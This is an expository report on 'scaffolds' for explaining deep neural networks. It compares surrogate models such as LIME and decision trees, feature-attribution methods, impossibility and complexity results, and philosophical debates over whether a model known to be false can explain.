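# Scaffolding Explanations of Deep Neural Networks

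## What a scaffold is and what it is meant to explain

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed rule. One common rule, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights are set by a training algorithm, which runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge writes the result as M_θ(x) = ŷ, where the network M, with its adjustable numbers θ, maps an input x to a prediction ŷ. For example, x might be the pixels of a photograph and ŷ a label for what the photograph shows, or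 x might be a sequence of amino acids and ŷ the shape of a protein.

Deep neural networks are opaque in the sense that even their own engineers cannot always explain why a given input led to a given output (Knoks and Raleigh 2022, *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*). The opacity that interests philosophers is different from a company's secrecy about its code, because it remains even when anyone can download the code and every weight. Boge starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all its epistemically relevant elements. Opacity is therefore relative to the person and the time. A network can be more opaque to a bank's customer than to the bank's engineers, and research can make it less opaque to both. Boge takes "epistemically relevant" to include whatever someone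 needs in order to understand the network, and a list of weights leaves most of that out.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that the list helps so little because of the way units combine. (XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence, the field that builds methods for explaining such systems.) In a nonlinear system, unlike a linear one, each input's contribution depends on the other inputs. For example, in a ReLU unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1), raising a from 0 to 1 changes nothing when b is 0 but adds 1 to the output when b is 1, so how much a matters depends on b. With two inputs, a reader can work through the cases on paper, but a large language model, a network trained to continue text, has billions of weights, and the dependencies run through many layers.

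The way neural networks are made makes this worse. A programmer who writes a tax calculator names the variables and knows what each step is for. Neural networks, as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts it, are grown and not built, so researchers typically do not know how a network does its task, and it may rely on concepts that are not obvious to people. There has been progress since then, but according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), methods that study a model's internals still give only partial explanations, and these cover processes simpler than the high-level abilities that make the models interesting.

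### Four things one might want explained

Suppose a bank uses a network to accept or refuse loan applications. Someone who asks for an explanation of the network could be asking for any of four things.

People may want to know why a model refused one particular applicant. Researchers call the answer a local explanation. The question usually implies a contrast (why refuse rather than accept?). Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that such questions almost never have a unique answer. A higher income might have reversed the refusal, but so might a longer credit history, and it is unclear what would make one the better explanation.

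Or they may want to know what the network does across all possible applicants. This calls for a global explanation, whose target is the whole function from inputs to outputs. Páez observes that a function with infinitely many input-output pairs is more like a law of nature than an event. Most philosophical theories of explanation are about single facts or events, so applying them to a whole function takes extra work.

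A third possible target is the internal computation, the steps by which the network gets from application to refusal. The network's input-output behaviour does not determine these steps, because different procedures can give the same outputs. A multiplication table and long multiplication, for example, give the same products. An explanation of the computation must therefore identify the roles of the network's components, which Rabiza lists as neurons, layers, circuits and patterns of activation.

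Finally, someone may ask how training produced this particular network. The answer would cite past loan records and the training procedure. Perhaps the bank's officers used to refuse applicants from one district, and the network learned to do the same from their records. Such answers are hard to establish because two copies of the same untrained network that see the same records in a different order can end up with different weights, influenced by different records.

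Páez separates the single prediction from the whole function, and Boge separates the process of prediction from the process of learning. The combined list of four, which also includes the internal computation, is original to this reference. The four are listed separately because an aid can explain one of them well without explaining the others.

All four concern the network. Knoks and Raleigh warn against confusing them with a different project, using a network to explain something in the world. If a network sorts photographs of moles into benign and malignant, we can ask why it classified a particular mole as malignant. We can also ask what makes moles malignant, which is a question about skin. The word "model" can cause confusion because it can mean either the network, as a model of moles, or a simplified model of the network.

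Much of the philosophical literature is about using deep networks to understand the world, rather than about understanding the networks themselves. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, asks under what conditions deep networks give people explanatory understanding of real phenomena, and Theriault, Burnston and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, ask this about the visual system. Boge holds that the ultimate aim in science is to understand phenomena, and that explaining the network is at most a step towards it. Oh and Jin, in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable network and a faithful explanation of it (one that reflects how the network really computes) do not together justify a claim about how the phenomenon is structured. They can suggest hypotheses, which then need support from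 elsewhere. The scaffolds discussed here are aids to understanding networks, and even a good one may not teach people anything about the phenomena the networks are applied to.

### Explanation, understanding and truth

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, most theories of scientific explanation assume that explaining differs from merely describing. A field guide to birds, for example, can be entirely accurate without explaining why any species looks or behaves as it does. The theories disagree about what an explanation provides that such a description lacks.

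One answer is laws. In the model that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948, an explanation is a deductive argument with true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature needed to derive the conclusion. For example, Newton's laws and the masses, positions and velocities of Mars and the sun together explain where Mars will be at a later time.

Another answer is that an explanation identifies causes. On the interventionist account, one of several rival views covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), one thing causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second or its probability. An explanation then has to show what would have happened if things had been different. A man's birth control pills do not explain why he isn't pregnant, since he would not have become pregnant without them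 either.

Mechanistic accounts go further than this, explaining a system's behaviour by its parts, what the parts do and how they are organized. A randomized trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without revealing anything about the drug's mechanism.

How these apply to networks is disputed, as the disagreement over laws shows. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher hold that complexity never makes a thing unexplainable. An image classifier's output can be deduced from a list of its weights and connections together with the pixel values of the image, and on their view this list is an explanans despite its enormous size. Páez replies that a list of weights is a conjunction of particular facts about one artefact, and that Hempel expressly denied that such conjunctions are laws. This reply has some force, although it is in some tension with Páez's own remark that a trained network, taken as a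 function, resembles a law. Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. That seems to be a mistake when the weights are available, because the trained network has one particular setting and anyone with the file can read it.

Even if Erasmus and colleagues are right that the full list explains the output, it would be of little use to anyone. Mattioli and colleagues also concede that the complete model and its training data might amount to a complete explanation, but one that no human could comprehend. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, makes the general point that understanding why something happens requires grasping a correct explanation as well as possessing it.

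Grasping is hard to define, but philosophers agree on some of its features. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person who understands something sees how its elements depend on one another, and many philosophers add that this gives the person certain abilities. For example, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. People's feeling that they understand something is an unreliable sign that they do. They often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but turn out to be badly wrong.

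John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle. Someone who studies a good map of Midtown Manhattan comes to understand the layout of Midtown. The map is the vehicle and the streets are the object. The map can also be the object, as when someone studies its colours and typefaces, but this is less usual.

Philosophers have traditionally held that explanation is factive, meaning that both the explanans (what does the explaining) and the explanandum (what is explained) must be true. They disagree about whether understanding is factive too, which bears on whether a vehicle must be accurate. Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding is factive. Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik argue that deliberate falsehoods in science, such as the assumption that gas molecules exert no forces on each other at a distance, can give real understanding of actual gases.

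### Scaffolds

In this report, a scaffold is an aid that someone adds to help a learner understand a network.

A scaffold is distinct from the network. A short decision tree (a chain of if-then questions) that an engineer has fitted to the network's outputs qualifies, but a printout of the weights does not, because it is the network in another format.

A scaffold is meant to help someone learn. An engineer might install that same decision tree on a phone because it runs faster than the network, and nobody would learn anything from it. Whether an object is a scaffold therefore depends partly on how it is used.

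A scaffold can also, in principle, be removed. Removing the tree doesn't change the network's computation, and a learner who has understood something keeps that understanding, for example as an ability to predict what the network will do with a new applicant. In practice, many people will never stop using the aid. A loan officer who has to consult the tree for every case may have a useful tool but very little understanding.

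In Greco's terms, a scaffold is a vehicle and the network is its object. The definition does not require a scaffold to be true or to be an explanation.

In AI engineering, "scaffolding" usually means the software around a language model that lets it act as an agent by calling the model repeatedly, running tools and feeding the results back in. This report does not discuss that kind of scaffolding further because its purpose is to extend what a model can do, not to explain the model.

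A few authors do use the word for explanations of networks, though there may well be others, and no established theory goes by the name of "scaffolding explanation". The closest match is machine-learning work by Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, who borrow the term from teaching, where it means support that a teacher adds to help students learn. Their teacher is a trained network and their student is a second network that learns to imitate it. During training the student has two goals: to match the teacher's outputs, and to match explanations of them, which here mark how much each part of the input mattered. Then the explanations go away. The researchers measure success on inputs that the student has not seen, as the share on which student and teacher give the same output:

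SIM(S, T) = the average, over held-out inputs x, of 1 if S(x) = T(x) and 0 if not.

Under this approach, an explanation is good if it raises the student's score. Fernandes and colleagues also tune the explanations based on how well the student then does without them. On text classification, image classification and rating machine translations, students with tuned explanations imitated the teacher better than students with explanations from earlier methods.

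The design captures the third mark because it tests the student after the support is removed. It has limits as a model of human learning. With only 500 film reviews to learn from and no explanations, the typical student already matched its teacher's output on about 82 percent of new reviews, so a good deal of imitation needs no scaffold. The score also measures only whether outputs match, so a student could score well while computing its answers quite differently from its teacher.

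Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, use the word more critically. Their "ontological scaffolds" are the categories, relationships and labels that people supply to make sense of a network's insides. Their example is a study by the AI company Anthropic, in which researchers traced how a language model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. To make their diagram readable, the researchers grouped many small internal features by hand under headings such as "Texas" and "capital". Pafla and colleagues worry that people will impose categories like these on a network and then mistake them for discoveries about it. The headings may still be right, and the Anthropic researchers also checked their reading by intervening on the features, a test that a bad grouping could have failed. But this scaffold is hard to remove,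 because the diagram means little to anyone without the headings.

The word "scaffolding" has related uses elsewhere. *SHIFT* (2025) proposes robots that adapt their verbal scaffolding to a person's attention and understanding, but these robots explain tasks, not neural networks. In epistemology, some philosophers hold that one person can pass understanding to another just by telling them, provided the hearer already has in mind the right "conceptual scaffolding".

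Scaffolds for networks come in at least three kinds. This grouping is the reference's own, and most of the philosophers it draws on write about surrogate models, idealization, post hoc explanation or understanding rather than scaffolds.

The surrogate is a simpler model that approximates the network's outputs and that people can follow. For the bank, this could be the decision tree or a formula that weighs income against debt.

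A step-by-step explanation divides what the learner has to grasp into parts and puts them in order. It might begin with a two-input network, like the single unit above, and add complications once the learner can predict what that network does.

In a guided dialogue, a person or program chooses what comes next based on the learner's questions and mistakes. This takes more than fluent conversation, as an imagined case from Pafla and colleagues shows. A clinic uses a score to decide which chest-pain patients to send quickly to a heart specialist. It adds 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised blood marker called troponin and half a point for age over 65, subtracts 1 if there is a clear cause outside the heart, and fast-tracks anyone who reaches 2. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points. A raised troponin result brings the score to 2.5, and the staff can see what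 changed the decision. The clinic then introduces a chatbot. When the staff ask what would happen if only the troponin result were different, it replies that this depends on the overall picture. The reply is fluent, but it doesn't answer the what-if question, so the staff can't use it to check the chatbot.

Anyone who builds any kind of scaffold must decide what to leave out, and Knoks and Raleigh explain why this is harder for deep networks than for most things scientists model. An economist who assumes perfectly rational buyers knows what the assumption omits and can judge when the omission will matter. But people build simplified models of a deep network because they do not know how it turns inputs into outputs, so they cannot easily tell which omitted features will turn out to be important.

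## Simple models that stand in for the network

A surrogate model imitates a network's outputs and treats the network itself as a black box. A local surrogate imitates the network near one input, and a global surrogate imitates it across all inputs. Both are post hoc explanations, made after training and without changing the network. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) argues for keeping the explanation separate from the model in this way. A bank can then replace its loan network and still explain decisions in the same format.

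### How LIME makes a local surrogate

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a widely used method. Suppose a network gives the film review "The plot is dull but the cast is wonderful" a score of 0.8, where 1 means certainly positive. LIME explains the score in four steps.

1. It perturbs the input, making thousands of altered copies of the review by deleting words at random.
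2. It queries the network, recording the score for each copy. Perhaps the score falls to 0.3 without "wonderful" and rises to 0.9 without "dull".
3. It weights the copies by nearness, so that a copy with one word missing counts for more than a copy with six words missing.
4. It fits a sparse linear model to the weighted scores. This model gives a number to each of a few words and adds up the numbers of the words present.

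The reader might see a weight of +0.5 for "wonderful" and −0.1 for "dull". The network may represent words as long lists of numbers, but the surrogate uses only whether each word is present, which people can follow. For photographs, LIME uses patches of similar neighbouring pixels and greys some of them out.

In symbols, LIME's explanation of the network f at the input x is

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimizes L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

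G is the family of simple models under consideration, here the linear ones. The term L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

The sum runs over the altered copies. Each copy appears as z, in the network's own format, and as z′, a list with a one for each word present and a zero for each word absent. The weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows. A copy at distance σ has a weight of about 0.37, and a copy at distance 2σ has a weight of about 0.02.

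The term Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Without it, the best imitation might use hundreds of words, too many for anyone to take in. Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for models with at most K words and to infinity for all others, which rules those out. Trying every set of K words would take too long, so LIME picks the words with Lasso, a regression method that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

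Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits. A classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to a tint that covers the whole picture, so no selection of patches can explain the label. If the network's output is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it well.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also tests whether LIME finds the features a classifier relies on. To know those features in advance, the researchers trained logistic regression models and decision trees on book and DVD reviews and limited each model to using ten words per review. On average, LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those words. The result is encouraging, but it concerns simple models, and for a deep network there is usually no known list of important features to check against.

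Another experiment tested what people learn from the explanations. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's highlighted patches for the same photographs, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change. The experiment also used a flaw that highlighted patches can show, which would not be true of a classifier that relied on a sepia tint.

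### Global surrogates and fidelity

To make a global surrogate for the bank's network, an engineer collects many applications, records the network's decision on each, and trains a decision tree to predict those decisions. The tree might refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40 percent of income, then refuse anyone with two missed payments, and accept the rest. Because the tree learns from the network's decisions rather than from whether applicants repaid their loans, a good surrogate also copies the network's mistakes. The idea of learning a readable model from a black box's predictions goes back at least to Craven and Shavlik in 1996.

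Fidelity is how closely a surrogate g matches a network f on a stated set of inputs D. When the outputs are labels, such as "accept" and "refuse", it is the share of inputs on which the two agree:

Fid(g, f; D) = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[g(x) = f(x)].

Here |D| is the number of inputs in D. Fernandes and colleagues scored their student network this way, counting 1 for each match and 0 otherwise. A tree that matches the network on 950 of 1,000 new applications has a fidelity of 0.95. When the outputs are numbers, a common alternative is the average squared difference between g(x) and f(x), where 0 is a perfect score. LIME's L is a weighted version of this average.

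A surrogate can have high fidelity and still explain little. If the network accepts 90 percent of applicants, a surrogate that accepts everyone has a fidelity of 0.9 but can't explain why an applicant was refused. Fidelity is also an average, so it wouldn't show whether the 50 applications on which the tree and the network disagree all came from one district.

Ribeiro and colleagues also build a global view from local surrogates by picking a few predictions whose explanations together cover as many of the important features as possible. They tried this with two text classifiers (not neural networks) that sorted documents into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The first scored 94.0 percent on held-out documents from the original collection and the second 88.6 percent, but on newly collected web pages the first scored 57.3 percent and the second 69.0 percent. Online workers with no expertise in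 machine learning saw explanations of six documents from each classifier, and most chose the second, which did better on the new pages but worse on the held-out documents.

### One surrogate for two networks

Two small networks show what fidelity leaves out. Network A has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden units:

A(x, y) = ReLU(2x − y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 3).

At the point (1, 1), the unit ReLU(2x − y) outputs 1 and the unit ReLU(x + y − 3) outputs 0, because x + y − 3 is −1 there, so the network outputs 1. At nearby points, too, only the first unit is active, so the network computes 2x − y and the linear surrogate g(x, y) = 2x − y is exact. At (2, 2), both units are active, and the surrogate gives 2 while the network gives 2 − 2·1 = 0.

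LIME's width σ determines whether it would find this surrogate. At (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the network outputs 0, 1 and 0. If σ is so large that all three points count about equally, the best straight line through them is flat, as if raising both inputs together made no difference. A line fitted to (0.9, 0.9), (1, 1) and (1.1, 1.1) correctly rises by 1 when both inputs rise by 1.

Network B has three hidden units and a constant:

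B(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − y + 3) − 3 − 2·ReLU(x + y − 3).

Near (1, 1), B's last unit is inactive, and the rest add up to x + (x − y + 3) − 3, which is again 2x − y. Near (2, 2), all of B's units are active, and both networks compute 6 − 3y. A and B therefore give the same outputs around both points. The surrogate 2x − y matches both networks exactly near (1, 1), and its error near (2, 2) is the same for both.

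The two networks still differ internally. Switching off ReLU(2x − y) in Network A makes the output 0 for all inputs near (1, 1). Switching off ReLU(x) in Network B leaves x − y, a result that switching off a single unit in A cannot produce.

Testing on more inputs sometimes tells the two apart. On the nine points whose coordinates are 0, 1 or 2, the surrogate matches Network A six times and Network B eight times, since at (0, 1), for example, A outputs 0 and B outputs −1. But this works only because A and B are different functions. The identity

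ReLU(2x − y) = 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(−x) − ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y) + ReLU(y − 2x)

holds for all x and y, so an engineer could use it to rebuild Network A with six hidden units, and the new network would give the old one's output on every possible input. Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity everywhere could not reveal which of the two it was imitating.

A surrogate can thus have perfect fidelity and still carry no information about which mechanism produces the network's output. Identifying the mechanism requires faithfulness to how the network computes that output. Müller, Toborek and colleagues draw the same distinction between external and internal fidelity in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*. They argue that several different models can imitate a network equally well, so a decision tree's success at matching predictions gives no reason to think that it reflects the network's reasoning.

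Near (1, 1), the surrogate 2x − y still correctly predicts that raising x by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, whichever network is running. The next section discusses whether a model that is wrong about the mechanism can count as an explanation.

### Disagreement between methods

LIME's word weights are an example of feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its part in an output. Other methods calculate the scores differently. A plain gradient measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. SHAP treats the features as players in a game and divides the output among them using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline input to the actual one.

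Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods conflict. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures was rank agreement, the share of the top k features that hold the same position in both methods' rankings. If one method ranks income, debt, age and another ranks income, age, debt, only income holds the same position, so the rank agreement is 1/3.

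For a neural network that sorted news sentences by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. With photographs, the results depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also alters the input, scored patches of the image, and their rank agreement was 0.85. Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, SmoothGrad, scored single pixels, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.001.

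In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. People can also manipulate methods such as LIME and SHAP to produce misleading explanations.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. At (1, −4), Network A outputs 6. Its gradient is 2 for x and −1 for y, which ranks x above y. Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, giving x a score of 2 and y a score of 4, which reverses the ranking. The first ranking is right that a small change in x affects the output more than an equal change in y, and the second is right that the current value of y contributes more of the 6. The danger is that a person could mistake one kind of ranking for the other.

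### When attributions do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this danger is severe for some of the most popular methods. Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the given input and its output for a baseline. It is linear if the scores for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of each model's scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, but LIME and plain gradients do not.

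A case with one input shows why completeness causes trouble. Compare

p(t) = ReLU(t) and q(t) = 3·ReLU(t) − 4·ReLU(t − 0.5).

The functions p and q both output 0 at the baseline t = 0 and 1 at t = 1, so a complete method must give t a score of 1 in both cases. But just above t = 1, p rises and q falls, so the score alone doesn't show whether a slightly higher t would raise or lower the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any moderately rich class of models, a complete and linear method can fail to improve on random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves. Neural networks easily meet the richness condition. The result covers practical tasks such as finding out what a rejected applicant should change, or whether a model uses a feature it should ignore.

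The theorem does not imply that SHAP fails on every network, and it does not settle how well LIME performs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question first, because querying the model repeatedly can then work better than many complex attribution methods. For example, to find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, the bank can run its network again with a higher income, which answers that question but no others.

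Correlated features create a different problem. Income and tax paid rise and fall together, so two copies of the bank's network could make nearly the same decisions while one relies mostly on income and the other on tax. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. ("Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores add up.) The two copies rely on the features in a different order, so a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about at least one. Leaving the pair unranked avoids this error but makes the ranking incomplete. They verified the argument with 305 theorems in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

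Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over many trained models. This makes the ranking of features more stable, but the average describes a family of possible networks rather than the one used to refuse the applicant.

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object to post hoc attribution more generally. Most networks do not use attribution scores to reach their outputs, so there may be no true scores for a method to discover, and Lobet and Chiaromonte call the results rationalizations. Their alternative is a network that computes its output from its explanation:

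ŷ = a + Σ π_i(x) · z_i.

Here the z_i are readable features, such as pixels, and the network computes new coefficients π_i(x) for each input. Because the output is just this sum, the coefficients accurately describe the last step.

The researchers tested the design on artificial images in which they knew which pixels mattered. One version classified the images accurately, but its coefficients picked out the relevant pixels hardly better than chance, so an explanation can be part of the computation and still be unreadable. Versions with a more suitable architecture beat Grad-CAM, a common post hoc method. Once the researchers tuned a threshold for each method's scores, however, these versions only matched Grad-CAM, and they needed extra training techniques to do so. The coefficients also come from a deep network, and why it produces them remains unexplained.

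### The cost of a guarantee

LIME is fast partly because it guarantees nothing about inputs that it has not sampled. Other researchers look for explanations with a mathematical guarantee. One kind is a sufficient reason, a set S of features whose values settle the output whatever values the other features take:

f(x_S; z_S̄) = f(x) for every input z,

where the features in S keep their values from x and all the others take theirs from z. If a network refuses everyone who has two missed payments and no collateral, those two facts are a sufficient reason for refusing such an applicant. Shorter reasons are easier to understand, so researchers usually want the smallest.

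In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) worked out how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of features that settles the output. They compared sets that settle it for one input (local) with sets that settle it for every input (global).

| Type of model | Smallest local reason | Smallest global reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
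| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| ReLU network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which computer scientists treat as manageable. Most believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still. For a network, even checking one proposed reason is coNP-complete, and finding the smallest reason may require checking exponentially many proposals.

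A bank that explains its network with a surrogate decision tree has a model that people can read, but finding the shortest guaranteed reason for one refusal can still be intractable if the tree is large.

The global problem is easier for trees and networks because one input can have exponentially many minimal reasons, whereas a function has only one minimal global reason. A program can find it by going through the features in any order and discarding each one if the rest still determine every output. For a network with n features, this takes about n calls to a verification tool, though each call may be slow. But a feature must stay if it matters for even one input, so the global reason often includes nearly every feature.

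Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, therefore studied a weaker requirement, that the features in S keep the output the same with probability at least δ:

Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ δ.

For a global reason, the average of this probability over all inputs x must be at least δ. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, a program can find a minimal global reason in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network. It can also find one whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. Local reasons remain NP-hard to find, and no efficient method can guarantee any bound on how far its answer is from the smallest. The efficient methods therefore explain only the network's overall behaviour on one dataset, while a refused applicant wants a local reason.

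The same difficulty arises when researchers look inside the network. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied the search for circuits, small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) reports that they proved finding concise circuits is typically NP-hard or worse. Oh concludes that strong guarantees of fidelity are unattainable except in very restricted cases, but still defends post hoc methods as a source of hypotheses for scientists to test.

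All these hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out an efficient method that works for every network, assuming the standard conjectures in complexity theory are true. They do not show that any particular network is hard to explain.

### A surrogate kept as a scientific theory

In response to the disagreement between methods, *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the people responsible for a network maintain one surrogate for as long as the network is in use, rather than produce a new explanation for every question. Developers, customers and auditors would all draw their explanations from this surrogate.

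This approach follows constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view of science. In this view, accepting a theory means believing that it fits everything observable and committing to use it, but doesn't require believing its claims about unobservable things. Müller and colleagues therefore require a surrogate that matches every recorded output of the network, so its fidelity on the record must be exactly 1. They also require a procedure for revising the surrogate when a new output conflicts with it, and documentation that lets outsiders check the work.

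One example is a network with four hidden layers of 32 units that uses seven physical measurements to sort abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three age classes. It classifies about 64 percent of the validation data correctly. Its surrogate is a set of rules. Each rule sets upper and lower limits on a few measurements, which define a box in the space of possible measurements, and assigns one class to every animal inside that box.

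An algorithm called CoBoT (Constructive Box Theoriser) builds the boxes. For each animal, it records the network's predicted class and uses LIME to find the measurements that contributed most to the prediction, with an initial limit of three. It then checks the boxes that use exactly those measurements. If there are none, it makes a box containing only the new animal. If the animal falls inside a box of its predicted class, nothing changes. If it falls outside every box, CoBoT tries to stretch a box of that class to include it, and makes a new box if stretching would cause a conflict. If it falls inside a box of a different class, CoBoT breaks up that box and regroups its animals. If two animals have identical values on the chosen measurements but different predicted classes, CoBoT allows one more measurement per rule and starts again from the full record.

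After 4,177 animals, the surrogate had 20 boxes, which used 16 different sets of measurements. Only 187 animals, or 4.5 percent, triggered a revision. CoBoT compares each animal with the existing boxes before adding it, so this is a fair test on new cases, and the low rate is impressive for so few rules.

However, LIME's choice of measurements seems to account for much of CoBoT's ability to match the network's predictions. With 20 boxes spread over 16 sets of measurements, at least 12 of the sets must have only one box, and so only one class. For the animals in those sets, knowing which measurements LIME picked was enough to know the network's prediction, and the limits of the box did not help to separate the classes. CoBoT also asks LIME to explain the class that the network has already predicted, so information about the prediction can leak into the choice of measurements. Applying the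 rules to a new abalone also requires running LIME on it first, which here meant querying the network on 5,000 altered copies. By the standard of removability in the previous section, the surrogate is hard to separate from the network it explains.

In their earlier paper, Müller and colleagues used LIME, hoping to connect the boxes to the network's actual reasoning. The 2026 paper wisely doesn't claim that connection. LIME works only from outputs, so with the same altered copies it would assign Networks A and B identical scores near (1, 1).

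The comparison with van Fraassen is imperfect, though, because his caution concerns things nobody can observe directly, such as electrons. Müller and colleagues treat a network's true reasoning as unobservable too, but anyone who has the weights can inspect the hidden units and switch them off one by one, which is enough to tell Network A from Network B. The analogy fits better for an outside auditor who can send inputs to a company's network but has no access to its weights.

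## Can a model known to be false explain

A surrogate can match a network's outputs while computing them differently, as 2x − y did for Networks A and B. Many critics conclude that surrogates do not explain networks at all. Their argument has four steps.

1. An explanation must be true.
2. A surrogate computes its outputs differently from the network.
3. The surrogate therefore misdescribes the network.
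4. So it does not explain the network's outputs. It only rationalizes them, like an official who refuses an application on a hunch and finds a respectable reason afterwards.

Step 1 is the factivity requirement, and step 2 holds by design, since a surrogate is meant to be simpler than the network. Step 3 follows less securely from step 2, because whether a surrogate misdescribes a network depends on what someone uses it to claim. The surrogate 2x − y misdescribes Network B if someone uses it to claim that a single unit computes 2x − y, but it correctly predicts how the output responds to small changes near (1, 1).

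### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that "explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched everything the original model computes, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. If people keep the black box, their explanation must therefore be inaccurate somewhere.

This argument is persuasive about global surrogates, because if a readable decision tree gave the network's decision on every possible application, the bank could use the tree instead. It is less persuasive about local surrogates, because an explanation can be incomplete and still be right about the part it covers. Near (1, 1), the formula 2x − y describes Network A exactly, but it could not replace the network because it fails at (2, 2).

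Rudin also points out that a surrogate with 90 percent agreement is wrong 10 percent of the time, and concludes that people can trust neither the surrogate nor the black box. The bank can partly address this by running both models on the application in question and discarding the surrogate whenever their decisions differ. But two models can reach the same decision using different features, and Rudin considers this the more important problem.

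The example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores. The model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, a surrogate could predict COMPAS's scores well with a rule such as "high risk because black", even though the rule would misdescribe how the program works.

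The danger is real, but it depends on the data used to train the surrogate. ProPublica used real people's records, in which race, age and criminal history are correlated. LIME instead trains its surrogate on altered copies of an input. If a network ignores race, changing only the race never changes its output, so LIME should give race a weight of about zero. Rudin's example is therefore a stronger objection to surrogates trained on past cases, like the bank's decision tree, than to those trained on altered copies.

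Rudin suggests that people stop calling such models explanations and call them "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Rudin thus concedes that they can contain true and useful information, so part of the dispute is about what to call them. Another of Rudin's complaints does not depend on the models being false. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected a network's output, can look nearly the same for different answers. For one picture, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" closely resembled the map of the evidence for "transverse flute". Each map might accurately show which pixels mattered and still leave out what the network did with them.

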